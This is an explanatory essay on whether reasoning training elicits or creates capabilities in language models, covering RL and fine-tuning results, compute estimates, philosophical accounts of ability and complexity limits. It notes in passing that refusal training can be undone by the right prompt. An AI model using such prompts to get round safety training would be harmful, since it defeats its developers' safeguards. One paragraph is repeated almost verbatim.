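# Does training a model to reason at length elicit a capability or create one?

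## Why longer reasoning raises a question about what training added

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Since 2024, much of this later training has aimed to make the model write out its reasoning at length before answering. Models trained this way solve mathematics and programming problems that they failed before, but they also use far more computation on each problem. Because the two changes occur together, researchers disagree about what the training contributed. Some think it elicited an ability the model already had from pretraining, while others think it created a new one.

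### From tokens to reasoning traces

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are typically fragments of words. It is autoregressive, which the glossary in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) defines as generating each token conditioned on the tokens that came before. Each run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, yields one new token. That token is added to the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and they do not change while the model answers.

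Every pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the question. A model that has to answer at once must solve the problem within that fixed number of successive steps. If it can write first, one pass can write down an intermediate result that a later pass can use. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the written tokens as a computational device that carries a process across separate passes, which have no memory of their own. It also warns that the text, read as English, is not a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer, even though the tokens can help later passes compute it.

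*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even when models can retrieve facts from their weights, they struggle with the simplest operations on those facts, such as comparing two of them, unless they write the facts down first. For example, a model might know the birth years of two composers but fail to say which composer was older without first writing the years down.

The reasoning trace, or "chain of thought" in older usage, is the text between the question and the final answer. Special markers often separate it from the answer. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), some recent models let the user choose how much computation to use on the trace. Its length therefore depends partly on that setting and only partly on the model's weights. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation developers used to train it.

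### Two ways to train the habit

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make each successive token of an example solution more probable. When a stronger model wrote the examples, this is called distillation. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that the mathematical objective is the same wherever the examples come from. The word "supervised" covers both a short textbook solution and a long trace from a much stronger model, although they carry very different information, so SFT can't be assumed to add little just because it works by imitation.

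Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the model's own attempts. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a model named R1-Zero in this way, starting from a model with pretraining only and using no example solutions at all. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program then rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format, and nothing in the reward judged the reasoning itself. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group by computing an advantage,

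advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward for correctness, so that reward contributes nothing to the update.

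RL of this kind can reinforce a success only if the model sometimes reaches it, which suggests that training elicits a capability. But the model changes as it trains, and late in training it may reach solutions that the original model would practically never have written. This gives some support to the view that training creates a capability.

From here on, "base model" means the model before the reasoning training under discussion, whether it had only pretraining or instruction training as well. "Reasoning-trained model" means the same model after that training, by either method.

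R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together during training. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. These are pass@1 figures, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Its responses grew steadily, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both score and length jumped. One training step changes the weights only slightly, so the jump suggests that the higher limit itself contributed to the better score. However, training continued under the new limit, so this run does not separate the effect of longer responses from the effect of training.

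### A latent capability that needs a workspace

The difficulty is clearest in *LIMO* (2025), which argues that training elicits reasoning capabilities "already latent" in the pretrained model. Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on only 817 worked solutions, and its scores in competition mathematics rose steeply. Their "less is more" hypothesis is that a few well-made demonstrations of how to reason are enough to bring out sophisticated reasoning if pretraining has encoded the domain's knowledge comprehensively. They hold that the number needed depends on how complete that knowledge is and how well the examples show the model how to use it, not on the difficulty of the task itself.

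Ye and colleagues also rely on something that pretraining does not supply. They write that effective reasoning requires substantial computation at the time of answering, and that long traces provide a "cognitive workspace" in which the model can unpack and apply what it knows. They attribute success to the knowledge and the workspace together. The knowledge may well have been there already, but if the workspace is new, it is unclear in what sense the capability to solve the problem was latent.

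A pupil may know the rules of long division but be unable to divide ten-digit numbers in her head. Giving her paper teaches her no arithmetic, and most people would say that she could divide all along. The comparison fits the models imperfectly, because in a sense the base model had paper too. Ye and colleagues ran every model under the same protocol, with a maximum output of 32,768 tokens. The models differ in how much of that allowance they use and whether they use it well.

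Models can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. In a side experiment, the same researchers graded solutions to 500 problems on five levels of quality and trained a model on each level. The model trained on the lowest level wrote an average of 230 tokens per response, while the model trained on the highest wrote 5,290, or 23 times as many. Most of the increase came between the second level, at 445 tokens, and the third, at 4,956. The researchers attributed the accompanying rise in accuracy to the quality of the reasoning in the examples. They may be right, but the models trained on better-graded examples also wrote much longer answers, and giving every model the same output limit did not hold length constant.

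### How much more computation

We can roughly estimate the size of the workspace. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, calculate that a forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, plus a term for attention, the mechanism by which the network draws on earlier tokens. The factor of two arises because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for computer code, explains.

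For a model of 32 billion parameters this comes to 2 × 32 × 10⁹ = 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Leaving attention aside,

- an answer of 500 tokens costs 500 × 6.4 × 10¹⁰ = 3.2 × 10¹³ operations;
- an answer of 16,000 tokens costs 16,000 × 6.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The long answer takes 32 times as much arithmetic. By the same formula, a model with about one trillion parameters would need the same amount of arithmetic for a 500-token answer, if it used all its parameters for every token.

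Attention widens the gap somewhat, because each new token has more earlier tokens to draw on. In the standard proportions that Kaplan and colleagues assume, the attention term is n/(12d) of the main term, where n is the length of the text and d is the width of the network (the number of components in its vector for each token). With a width of 5,000, for example, attention adds less than 1% to the compute for the short answer and about 27% to the compute for the long one, which raises the ratio between them from 32 to about 40. The estimate without attention is good enough for what follows, but it would not be for much longer traces.

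### Four scores and three comparisons

Training changes both the weights and the inference compute, so to separate their effects, a test must vary each while holding the other fixed. This requires four scores on the same set of problems, one for each combination of weights and compute.

| | Short budget (say 500 tokens) | Long budget (say 16,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | A | B |
| **Reasoning-trained model** | C | D |

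Most published gains come from a default comparison, in which each model answers with no set length. A base model tends to write little and a reasoning-trained model a great deal, so the reported gain is roughly D − A. A fixed-budget comparison holds both models to the same short budget, set in advance, and measures C − A. A matched-budget comparison gives the base model as much inference compute as the reasoning-trained model uses, and measures D − B.

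Two of the cells, B and C, are hard to measure. For B, a base model that stops after 500 tokens will not generate 16,000 just because the limit allows it. The evaluator can try to make it continue in one long trace, where each step can use the last (serial compute), or can collect many separate attempts and combine their answers (parallel compute). Thirty-two attempts of 500 tokens take about as much compute as one trace of 16,000, but no attempt can build on another. B may therefore differ between the two methods, so the evaluator has to state which one they used. For C, a reasoning-trained model limited to 500 tokens may be cut off before it reaches an answer, so C can fall below A even if the training did no harm to what the model knows.

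The default gain splits into parts as follows. Begin with the base model and lengthen its budget, then change its weights:

D − A = (B − A) + (D − B).

The last bracket is the effect of training at the long budget. Part of it would have appeared at the short budget too, and that part is C − A. Taking it out leaves (D − B) − (C − A), so that

D − A = (B − A) + (C − A) + (D − B − C + A).

The first term on the right is what a longer budget does for the base model, and the middle term is what training does for short answers. The final term, which statisticians call an interaction, can also be written as (D − C) − (B − A). It measures how much more the trained model gains from a long budget than the base model does.

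Suppose, with invented scores, that A is 20%, B 35%, C 25% and D 70%. The default gain is 50 percentage points. Of these, 15 come from the longer budget alone (35 − 20), 5 from training alone (25 − 20), and 30 from the interaction (70 − 35 − 25 + 20). An evaluator who held both models to 500 tokens would report that training added 5 points, and one who gave both the longer budget would report 35. If B were 65% instead, the interaction would be zero and the gain at the longer budget only 5 points, but the default gain would still be 50, so the default comparison does not distinguish the two cases. The split is only arithmetic on scores, which cannot exceed 100%. If a base model already scores 95% with a long budget, there is little room for an interaction to show, however much training improved its use of tokens.

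Nor does any one term have a single cause. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought (2026)* observes that prompting a model to reason step by step changes the visible trace and the amount of computation together. B − A might thus reflect the content of what the model writes, or the additional passes whatever the content, and the paper sets out the latter view, that generic serial compute explains most apparent gains in reasoning, as a hypothesis in its own right. (Its own preference is for a further view, which places the reasoning mainly in the network's internal states.)

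The short-budget gain can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) studied hybrid models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Further training in the mode without a trace raised scores in that mode, but not to the level the original model reached with a trace. In the notation of the table, C was above A and below B. Shifting the original model's internal activations along a single direction reproduced much of the gain, and reversing the shift in the trained models removed it. The researchers infer that a substantial share of the improvement came from reasoning behaviour that the original model could already use in its other mode. The comparison with short budgets is inexact, since these models could reason at length from the start and switching off the trace does not by itself cap the number of tokens. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat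 every gain in C as a new ability.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models (2026)* offers one interpretation that fits the interaction well. Later training may improve how a model supplies context for its own subsequent computation, while drawing on capabilities it already had. For instance, the training might change when the model relies on an intermediate result and when it checks or revises it. The model would then be combining steps it could already perform into a new, successful sequence. Whether that counts as elicitation depends on how one defines a capability.

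### Two simple answers

One reply to the whole question is that the model could do it all along. *Physics of Language Models* supports this by reporting a common observation that RL with automatically checkable rewards mostly sharpens reasoning paths the base model already has. The reply assumes that a model can already do whatever it would do with about thirty times its usual computation. It also assumes that the base model would use that computation well, so that B is close to D. If B is far below D, a defender can still say that closing the gap took only a little training. But that is a claim about how easily the weights can change, and the example of the pupil with her paper no longer illustrates it.

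The opposite reply is that the model can now compute what it could not before. This reply also has some support, since *Physics of Language Models* adds that prolonged RL can expand the set of reasoning paths. But it treats the base model's short answer as the limit of what that model can do, and it credits the new weights with work that the additional tokens might have done for the old ones. If the base model scored as well with the same number of tokens, training would mostly have added the habit of using them. Li and Liu argue that a higher score is evidence that training changed what a model tends to do, but that further evidence is needed to show a change in what the model can practically reach.

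## What it means to say that a model already has a capability

Whether training elicits a capability or creates one depends on what "could" means when we ask what the base model could do. Two researchers may agree on every measurement and still answer that question differently, because they hold different conditions fixed.

A hypothetical case helps to compare the accounts. Given a certain mathematics problem, a base model always writes about 500 tokens and gives a wrong answer. Raising the output limit changes nothing, because the model stops well short of it. But if something made the model continue to 8,000 tokens, it would reach the right answer in 60% of attempts. Whether the model can already solve the problem depends largely on what would make it continue, which the description leaves open.

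### "Can" and the facts held fixed

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1976 that he could speak Finnish in one sense but not in another. Unlike an ape, he had a larynx and nervous system that allowed him to speak it, but he had never learned the language. On his view, whether he could speak Finnish depends on which of these facts are considered, so both answers are true. The mistake is to switch from one set of facts to the other in the middle of an argument.

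Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, summarizes the theory as the claim that someone can do a thing, relative to certain facts, if and only if those facts are compatible with their doing it. For a language model, the counterpart of the larynx is presumably the architecture (the number and arrangement of the layers), and the counterpart of having learned Finnish is the weights. The base model can solve the problem relative to its architecture alone, but so can an untrained network with the same architecture, since some setting of its weights would solve it. This sense of "can" is too broad to be useful. The base model can also solve the problem relative to its architecture and weights, if the length of the answer is left free. It cannot solve the problem if the length at which it ordinarily stops is also held fixed.

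So those who say training elicits the capability let the length of the model's reasoning vary, while those who say training creates it hold that length fixed. The parallel with Finnish is imperfect, though, because a larynx and a course of lessons are separate things, whereas the base model's mathematical knowledge and its habit of stopping early are both in the same weights. Someone has to intervene from outside the model to vary the length without changing the weights.

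Garrett thinks the theory is false as it stands. A man who never learned Finnish could, without contradiction, utter perfect Finnish. Lewis's ignorance of Finnish is therefore logically compatible with his speaking it, and the theory wrongly implies that he can speak it relative to that ignorance. Logical compatibility is too weak a condition for having an ability. Garrett also reports a complaint by James Van Cleve, who imagines a man menaced by a crocodile. Whether the man can escape seems to have an answer, and telling him that he can relative to some facts and can't relative to others doesn't help him. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may have the same complaint.

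In notes found after his death, Lewis tried a different account, on which a person is able to do something if there are no obstacles to it. An obstacle is a robust preventer, meaning something that would stop them and that "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". The base model's early stopping prevents success, so the question is how robust that stopping is. If one extra sentence in the prompt is enough to keep the model going, the preventer was fragile and the model was able all along. But the model faces a real obstacle if it stops at 500 tokens under every modest change of wording and sampling. Robustness comes in degrees, so on this account a model can be more or less able to do something.

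Garrett objects that some inabilities involve no obstacle. A person can't sit and stand at the same time, for example, but no obstacle prevents it. Some failures at short length may be of this kind. If a problem needs more successive steps than one forward pass contains, the model can't answer immediately, even though no obstacle is in the way, and a slightly different situation would not help. The complexity results in the next section concern inabilities of this kind.

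### General ability and ability on the occasion

Philosophers also distinguish what someone can do in general from what they can do here and now. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with baseball, where saying that Jian can hit a home run is different from saying that he can hit one on the next pitch. They apply the distinction to a model behind a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful text before the user sees it. The model and filter together cannot produce such a text, but the model keeps the general ability, just as a person keeps the ability to break a vase when padding around the vase "masks" that ability.

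A hard limit of 500 tokens is a mask in this sense, because a reasoning-trained model under that limit still has the ability but no opportunity to use it. The base model in the example is harder to classify because nothing external limits it. It has room for thousands of tokens but stops after 500, so the obstacle is part of the model itself. It is more like a swimmer who knows the strokes but panics in deep water than a swimmer in handcuffs, and people disagree about whether the panicking swimmer can swim.

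A related distinction comes from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and counts prompt format, context length and output constraints among the factors that affect performance. For example, a base model may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions.

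Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without assuming that a model knows anything. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student performs well by cheating or a knowledgeable student performs badly because of nerves. They think researchers who study language models watch for good performance without competence but tend to overlook competence behind poor performance.

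That is a fair complaint, but the definition depends heavily on what counts as "ideal conditions". An examiner who calms the student down improves the conditions, but whispering the method goes beyond that. A prompt that gets the base model to write 8,000 tokens could be either kind of help, depending on what it contains.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts two ways to define a capability. Under the first, a model has a capability over a stated set of inputs if its outputs on those inputs approximate the right function. Under the second, it has the capability if some circuit within it computes the function, whether or not that circuit is ever active. The first definition doesn't settle whether a base model already has the capability, because the answer depends on which inputs are chosen. The base model fails when given only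 the problem, but may succeed when the input also includes a suitable instruction or the opening of a long trace. The second definition looks more objective, but a solution that takes 8,000 tokens need not correspond to any one circuit. The weights may contain a circuit for each kind of step and none for the whole problem. An investigator who found all of these circuits would still have to decide whether having them amounts to having the capability.

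### More paper, no new instructions

Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that failing a test always shows a lack of competence. Anyone who assumes this overlooks auxiliary factors, which can cause failure but aren't part of the competence being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factors.

A model can fail a test of a capability it already has because the test also requires another ability. For example, models often do worse when asked in words which of two sentences is grammatical than when an evaluator compares the probabilities they assign to the sentences, because the verbal question also requires the ability to make judgements about grammar. One mechanism can also interfere with another. A small network may have learned a general method for modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) but still make errors until further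 training removes the answers it had memorised. Finally, the model may have too little computation to use the capability, much as a student may fail to solve a problem in her head but succeed at once with pen and paper.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that writes nothing down before it answers. Instead, it repeats an internal step as many times as its operator chooses. The model had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. Its weights did not change. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that a model's failure on a small budget of reasoning tokens is not reliable evidence that it lacks competence.

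The conclusion seems right for these two examples, where extra room was enough by itself. The student had already learned how to work on paper, and the experimental model's designers had built it to benefit from more repetitions. But we can't assume that the base model in the 8,000-token case has had any such preparation.

One way to test whether a system already has a capability is to give it more room to work and change nothing else, including its instructions. If it then succeeds, it had the capability before and lacked only the room. If it must also learn how to use the room, it was missing something else too. For example, a child who has only ever added in her head gets little from a blank sheet of paper until someone shows her how to set the numbers out in columns.

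On a strict reading, the base model fails the test. The evaluator raised the output limit to 32,000 tokens, and the answer was as short and as wrong as before. One could reasonably object that a higher limit doesn't give the model any more computation unless it generates more tokens. The evaluator could make it do so by blocking the marker that ends its answer.

Preventing a model from ending its reasoning conveys little except that it should continue. The evaluator must still follow a rule fixed in advance that does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If the evaluator intervenes only when the answer is wrong, each intervention reveals a mistake, which is useful information about the problem. Under a rule that avoids this, the model may fill the extra space with repetition, in which case it had room to reason further but could not use it. Or it may find and correct its error, in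 which case it is hard to see what else training would have had to supply for this problem except the habit of continuing.

Other interventions give the model more information. A prompt might advise it to check each step and to try another method when stuck. A worked example shows how a person or a stronger model does this, and an outline of the solution gives away part of the answer. The test therefore works best as a scale of how much information a successful intervention gave the base model beyond room to work. The experiments on matched computation and on intervention, described in later sections, fall at different points on this scale.

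### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin offer the most developed philosophical account made specifically for these systems. Roughly, they say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and do not mean to imply that the model has a will.

Their account begins with a simpler proposal, which they think most practitioners hold without saying so: a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it does the task reliably. They take the model to be its architecture and weights, and count the prompt, the rule for picking tokens and the other machinery around the network as background conditions. This proposal handles the model that fails because of an awkward prompt, but it also counts accidental successes as capabilities. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for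 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without adding the two numbers.

So they also require that there be some background conditions under which the model succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. We can test whether an output is directed at addition by changing the question. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The model that obeys the order to print 57 fails this test because its answer stays the same when the number changes.

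Under the rough formulation, the base model seems to lack the capability in the 8,000-token case. Its short answers presumably depend on the numbers in the problem and not on the wording, so they count as attempts, and all of them fail. Under the exact formulation, if a 60% success rate counts as "reliably", the base model already had the capability and training elicited it. This formulation requires only that the conditional hold under *some* background conditions. The rule for picking tokens is one of those conditions, and when the rule blocks the ending marker, the attempts mostly succeed.

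The account also shows how reasoning training differs from training models to refuse harmful requests, another familiar case of hidden ability. Harding and Sharadin hold that refusal training mostly leaves the capability alone and changes how often the model tries, which is why the right prompt can undo the change. They say that asking for step-by-step reasoning instead changes how likely an attempt is to succeed. A base model that answers a hard problem in 500 tokens is already trying to solve it. If it has a latent capability, it lacks an effective way of trying.

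A woman may dance well when she stops thinking about it and flail whenever she tries to dance. We can still say that she is able to dance if trying something else, such as listening to the music, would result in her dancing, and if that alternative is practically available to her. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out, given the prompt and the other conditions. Writing out a long check of its own work is hardly available to the base model when it is given only the problem, but might be quite available after a sentence of encouragement.

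The phrase "some background conditions" is the weak point, because it could cover a prompt that contains the complete solution. Harding and Sharadin can exclude this case because the output would be best explained as repetition. Their answer less clearly settles intermediate cases, in which the prompt supplies the plan and the model carries it out. They add that when the machinery around a network becomes complex enough, the two together are better regarded as a new model, but they admit that where to draw this line is largely a matter of convention.

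This may not settle the intermediate cases, in which a prompt supplies the plan and the model carries it out. They add that when the machinery around a network is complex enough, the two together are better regarded as a new model, but they admit that where to draw the line is largely a matter of convention.

### If every text has some probability

One objection to all of these accounts would make the question trivial. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, usually tiny but not zero, so any text has some chance of appearing, including a perfect solution to our problem. If "could" means that the chance is above zero, every base model could already do everything, and no training has ever created a capability.

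Harding and Sharadin reject this reading using an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. UNIFORM can produce any text a real model can, but it has hardly any abilities. Garrett objected to Lewis's theory on the same grounds, that the mere possibility of doing something is not enough for having the ability to do it.

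Whether a model already has a capability depends on the total probability of all the traces that would count as success. The probability of a single trace is a poor test because all long texts are improbable. If a model gives each token it writes a probability of one half, a particular trace of 8,000 tokens has a probability of 0.5⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸, even when the trace is typical of that model.

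Li and Liu accept the point about non-zero probabilities and conclude that mathematical possibility is too weak a test of whether a model has a capability. They instead use accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, decoding (the rule for picking tokens), search, optimisation, and how far training may move the model from its starting point. On their account, training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creates one when it changes the set.

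The argument rests on a formula for what RL does when it includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives response y to question x, let R(x, y) be the reward, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The distribution that best balances reward against penalty is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind multiplies what was there already. It raises each response by a factor that depends on its reward, and anything with probability zero stays at zero.

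The factor can be very large. Suppose that correct responses have a total probability of 0.1% and earn a reward of 1, while wrong ones earn 0. With β = 0.5, the correct responses gain a factor of e², about 7.4, and their probability rises only to 0.7%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and their probability rises to 96%. A benchmark score can therefore jump steeply even if training only reweights behaviour that the base model already produced once in a thousand attempts.

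The formula alone, however, does not answer the triviality objection, because with a small enough β it will lift a response from one chance in a trillion to near certainty. But it describes the ideal end point of training, not how training could get there. If an algorithm samples 16 attempts per question, as DeepSeek's did, a one-in-a-thousand success has a 1.6% chance of appearing in any one group, so over many groups it will appear in some. A one-in-a-trillion success will almost never appear, so the algorithm will have almost no chance to reinforce it. The definition therefore has to include the finite budgets.

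Li and Liu distinguish four regimes, according to where the desired behaviour lies for the base model:

- In a basin, the model produces the behaviour regularly under ordinary sampling, and training makes it steadier.
- In a tail, the complete behaviour is rare in single attempts but turns up when one draws many. Training that makes it common can look like creation, but Li and Liu class it as elicitation.
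- Behind a barrier, success requires a series of improbable or unstable intermediate states, and ordinary sampling does not reliably get through them. Training has to be joined to something that changes how the model generates its attempts, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions or a reward for good intermediate steps.
- In the unsupported regime, the behaviour is out of reach for this model, budget and training process. It would take new information, different tools or further pretraining.

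They list long reasoning among the things that can have a barrier structure, near the edge of what is accessible, but they don't say that reasoning training always crosses a barrier. Training is closer to tail reweighting if it makes traces that the base model already sampled highly probable, and otherwise it is closer to discovery. To find out which happened with a particular base model, someone has to sample that model heavily and look for complete successful traces, because this can't be determined from a conceptual framework alone.

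In the 8,000-token case, even that would not be enough, because the base model never writes so much unprompted. A million ordinary samples would contain no successful trace, so the behaviour does not seem to lie in a tail. But when the ending marker is blocked, the model succeeds in 60% of attempts, which puts the behaviour in a basin. Li and Liu say that the regions are relative to a decoding policy, among other things, so a new rule for ending answers might only reveal what was already accessible, in which case training elicits the capability. But they also say that crossing a barrier means changing the process that generates the attempts, which a new rule for ending answers also does. On that description, training creates the capability. Both descriptions are consistent with their framework.

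The example also shows that barriers may differ a good deal between models. Here the one difficult step is continuing past the point where the model would normally stop, and the rest is fairly easy. Another base model might have to get through dozens of steps, each of which could easily go wrong. A small intervention could be enough for the first model but wouldn't help the second.

### A threshold for success

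Another way to make "practically" more precise is to set numerical thresholds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, define capability on each problem by the probability that a single sampled attempt is correct. If 128 attempts all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true probability is below about 3/128, or 0.023. They count the model as incapable below this value. They count it as capable from 0.125 upwards, because eight attempts then produce at least one success on average, although at exactly 0.125 all eight still fail about a third of the time. They class problems in between as transitional.

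Wang and colleagues' main argument concerns problems with several steps. If a model gets each of five steps right with probability 0.3, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, which is well within the incapable range. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability for the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and the model now counts as capable. Training has only amplified the model's skill at each step, but by this definition it has created a new capability to solve the whole problem. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models by RL on single operations in four algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Success on these longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

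The experiment supports the arithmetic but can't justify the label. Wang and colleagues write that a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, and 128 attempts are not exhaustive. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 has a 73% chance of failing all 128, but it would succeed about five times in 2,000 attempts. Li and Liu would then find the behaviour in the tail and call the same training elicitation. The two verdicts differ only because each side has a different view of how many samples it is reasonable to draw.

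A fixed threshold does at least show how sensitive long reasoning is to the reliability of each step. Suppose a model reasons for 8,000 tokens, in 40 steps of 200 tokens each, and every step has to be right. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the model succeeds with probability 0.015 and counts as incapable. At 95% per step, the probability is 0.129, just enough to count as capable. A small improvement in every step would therefore carry the model across the whole transitional range. The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic for real traces, since a model that catches its own errors can succeed more often than this calculation suggests.

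In the original example, the base model's success rate on ordinary samples is zero, which is below the threshold, so training creates the capability. But if the evaluator measured the rate with the ending marker blocked, it would be 0.6, which is above the threshold, and the base model would already have the capability.

### Prompting, steering and a little training

A third working criterion is based on the kind of intervention needed, with no numerical threshold. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering, as in *Thinking Leakage*, changes the network's internal activations as it answers but leaves its weights unchanged. They count a capability as present only if average performance over a range of questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline and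 small changes in wording don't destroy it.

This is close to how many researchers talk, and it lets us classify the 8,000-token case once we know what would make the model continue. The capability was latent if a sentence in the prompt or a shift in activations would be enough, and absent if only new weights would. Blocking the ending marker is a less obvious case because it is neither prompting nor steering in the usual sense, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so it is more natural to call a capability it reveals latent.

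It is simple to count a capability as already present whenever it can be obtained without changing the weights, but this rule may misclassify some cases. In some of their experiments, Balasubramanian and colleagues obtained the steering direction by comparing a base model with its trained counterpart, then applied it to a larger base model. No one trained the larger model, but the direction was itself a product of training. It gives the larger model much more help than room to write would, and how close that help comes to full instruction depends on what the direction conveys. A long, detailed prompt raises the same problem. Conversely, a change to the weights might only make the ending marker less likely, which would teach the model nothing about mathematics.

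Because of that possibility, a further criterion allows small changes to the weights. Harding and Sharadin hold that a fine-tuned model is strictly a different model, so its success is not the base model's, but they still regard it as indirect evidence. If a model can be made to succeed with very little computation compared with its original training, that suggests it already had the ability. They propose that the amount of computation needed might measure how hard the ability is to elicit. In practice, researchers often count demonstrations instead, as Ye and colleagues did with their 817 worked solutions.

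The obvious test for the base model in the example is to train it on a few long solutions to other problems and then give it this one again. If it now writes 8,000 tokens and succeeds, most people would say that the model could already do the mathematics and that the examples taught it a way of working. Success would be evidence that the model already had the capability, but it doesn't define what having the capability means. The evidence also depends on the assumption that so little training could not have supplied what was missing, and even a few examples can contain a lot of information. The evidence is fairly strong if the examples only show the model that it should continue, check and start again. But the training may have taught it something new if they also contain methods that the base model never produces, however long it writes.

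## What complexity theory proves about short and long answers

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources, such as time and memory, needed to solve them. Theorists have used it to prove limits on what a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, can compute before it writes anything. These limits hold for any values of the weights, so training cannot remove them, but a transformer can overcome them by writing a long enough reasoning trace before it answers.

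### Why each written token adds serial steps

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector for every position in the text, using the layer below's output at that position and earlier ones. Within a pass, information never moves back to a lower layer, so it travels at most L steps in a model with L layers, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes. One layer can do a vast amount of arithmetic in parallel, but a calculation that depends on another's result usually has to happen in a later layer.

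Writing a token gets around this. In a 60-layer model, the next pass takes the token in at the bottom layer, so a result that needed all 60 layers becomes the input to 60 more. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A trace of 1,000 tokens allows up to 60,000 successive layers. Each token carries little information, only about 17 bits if it is chosen from 100,000. Later passes can also look up the vectors of earlier positions, but each layer can use only those from lower layers, so only the token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom.

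The content of what the model writes therefore matters. A row of dots gives later passes more positions to work with in parallel, but it carries no result forward and so adds no serial steps. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only dots, as many as there would have been tokens in a solution, and did no better than when it answered directly. *Ceiling of a Task* proves more generally that if filler or a restatement of the question replaces the trace, accuracy can be no higher than a shallow circuit could reach. This counts against one hypothesis from the first section, that additional passes help whatever their content. At least for serial problems, the tokens have to record intermediate results.

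### Two classes of problems

Theorists usually compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how long a computation must take even with unlimited parallel processors.

The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of that length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists the permitted gates as AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. These circuits can multiply and divide long numbers. The class P contains the problems, such as solving a system of linear equations, that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no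 faster than a power of the input length.

Everything in TC0 is also in P. Theorists widely believe that P is much larger, but nobody has proved it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. Most of the results below therefore depend on an unproved assumption that two complexity classes are different.

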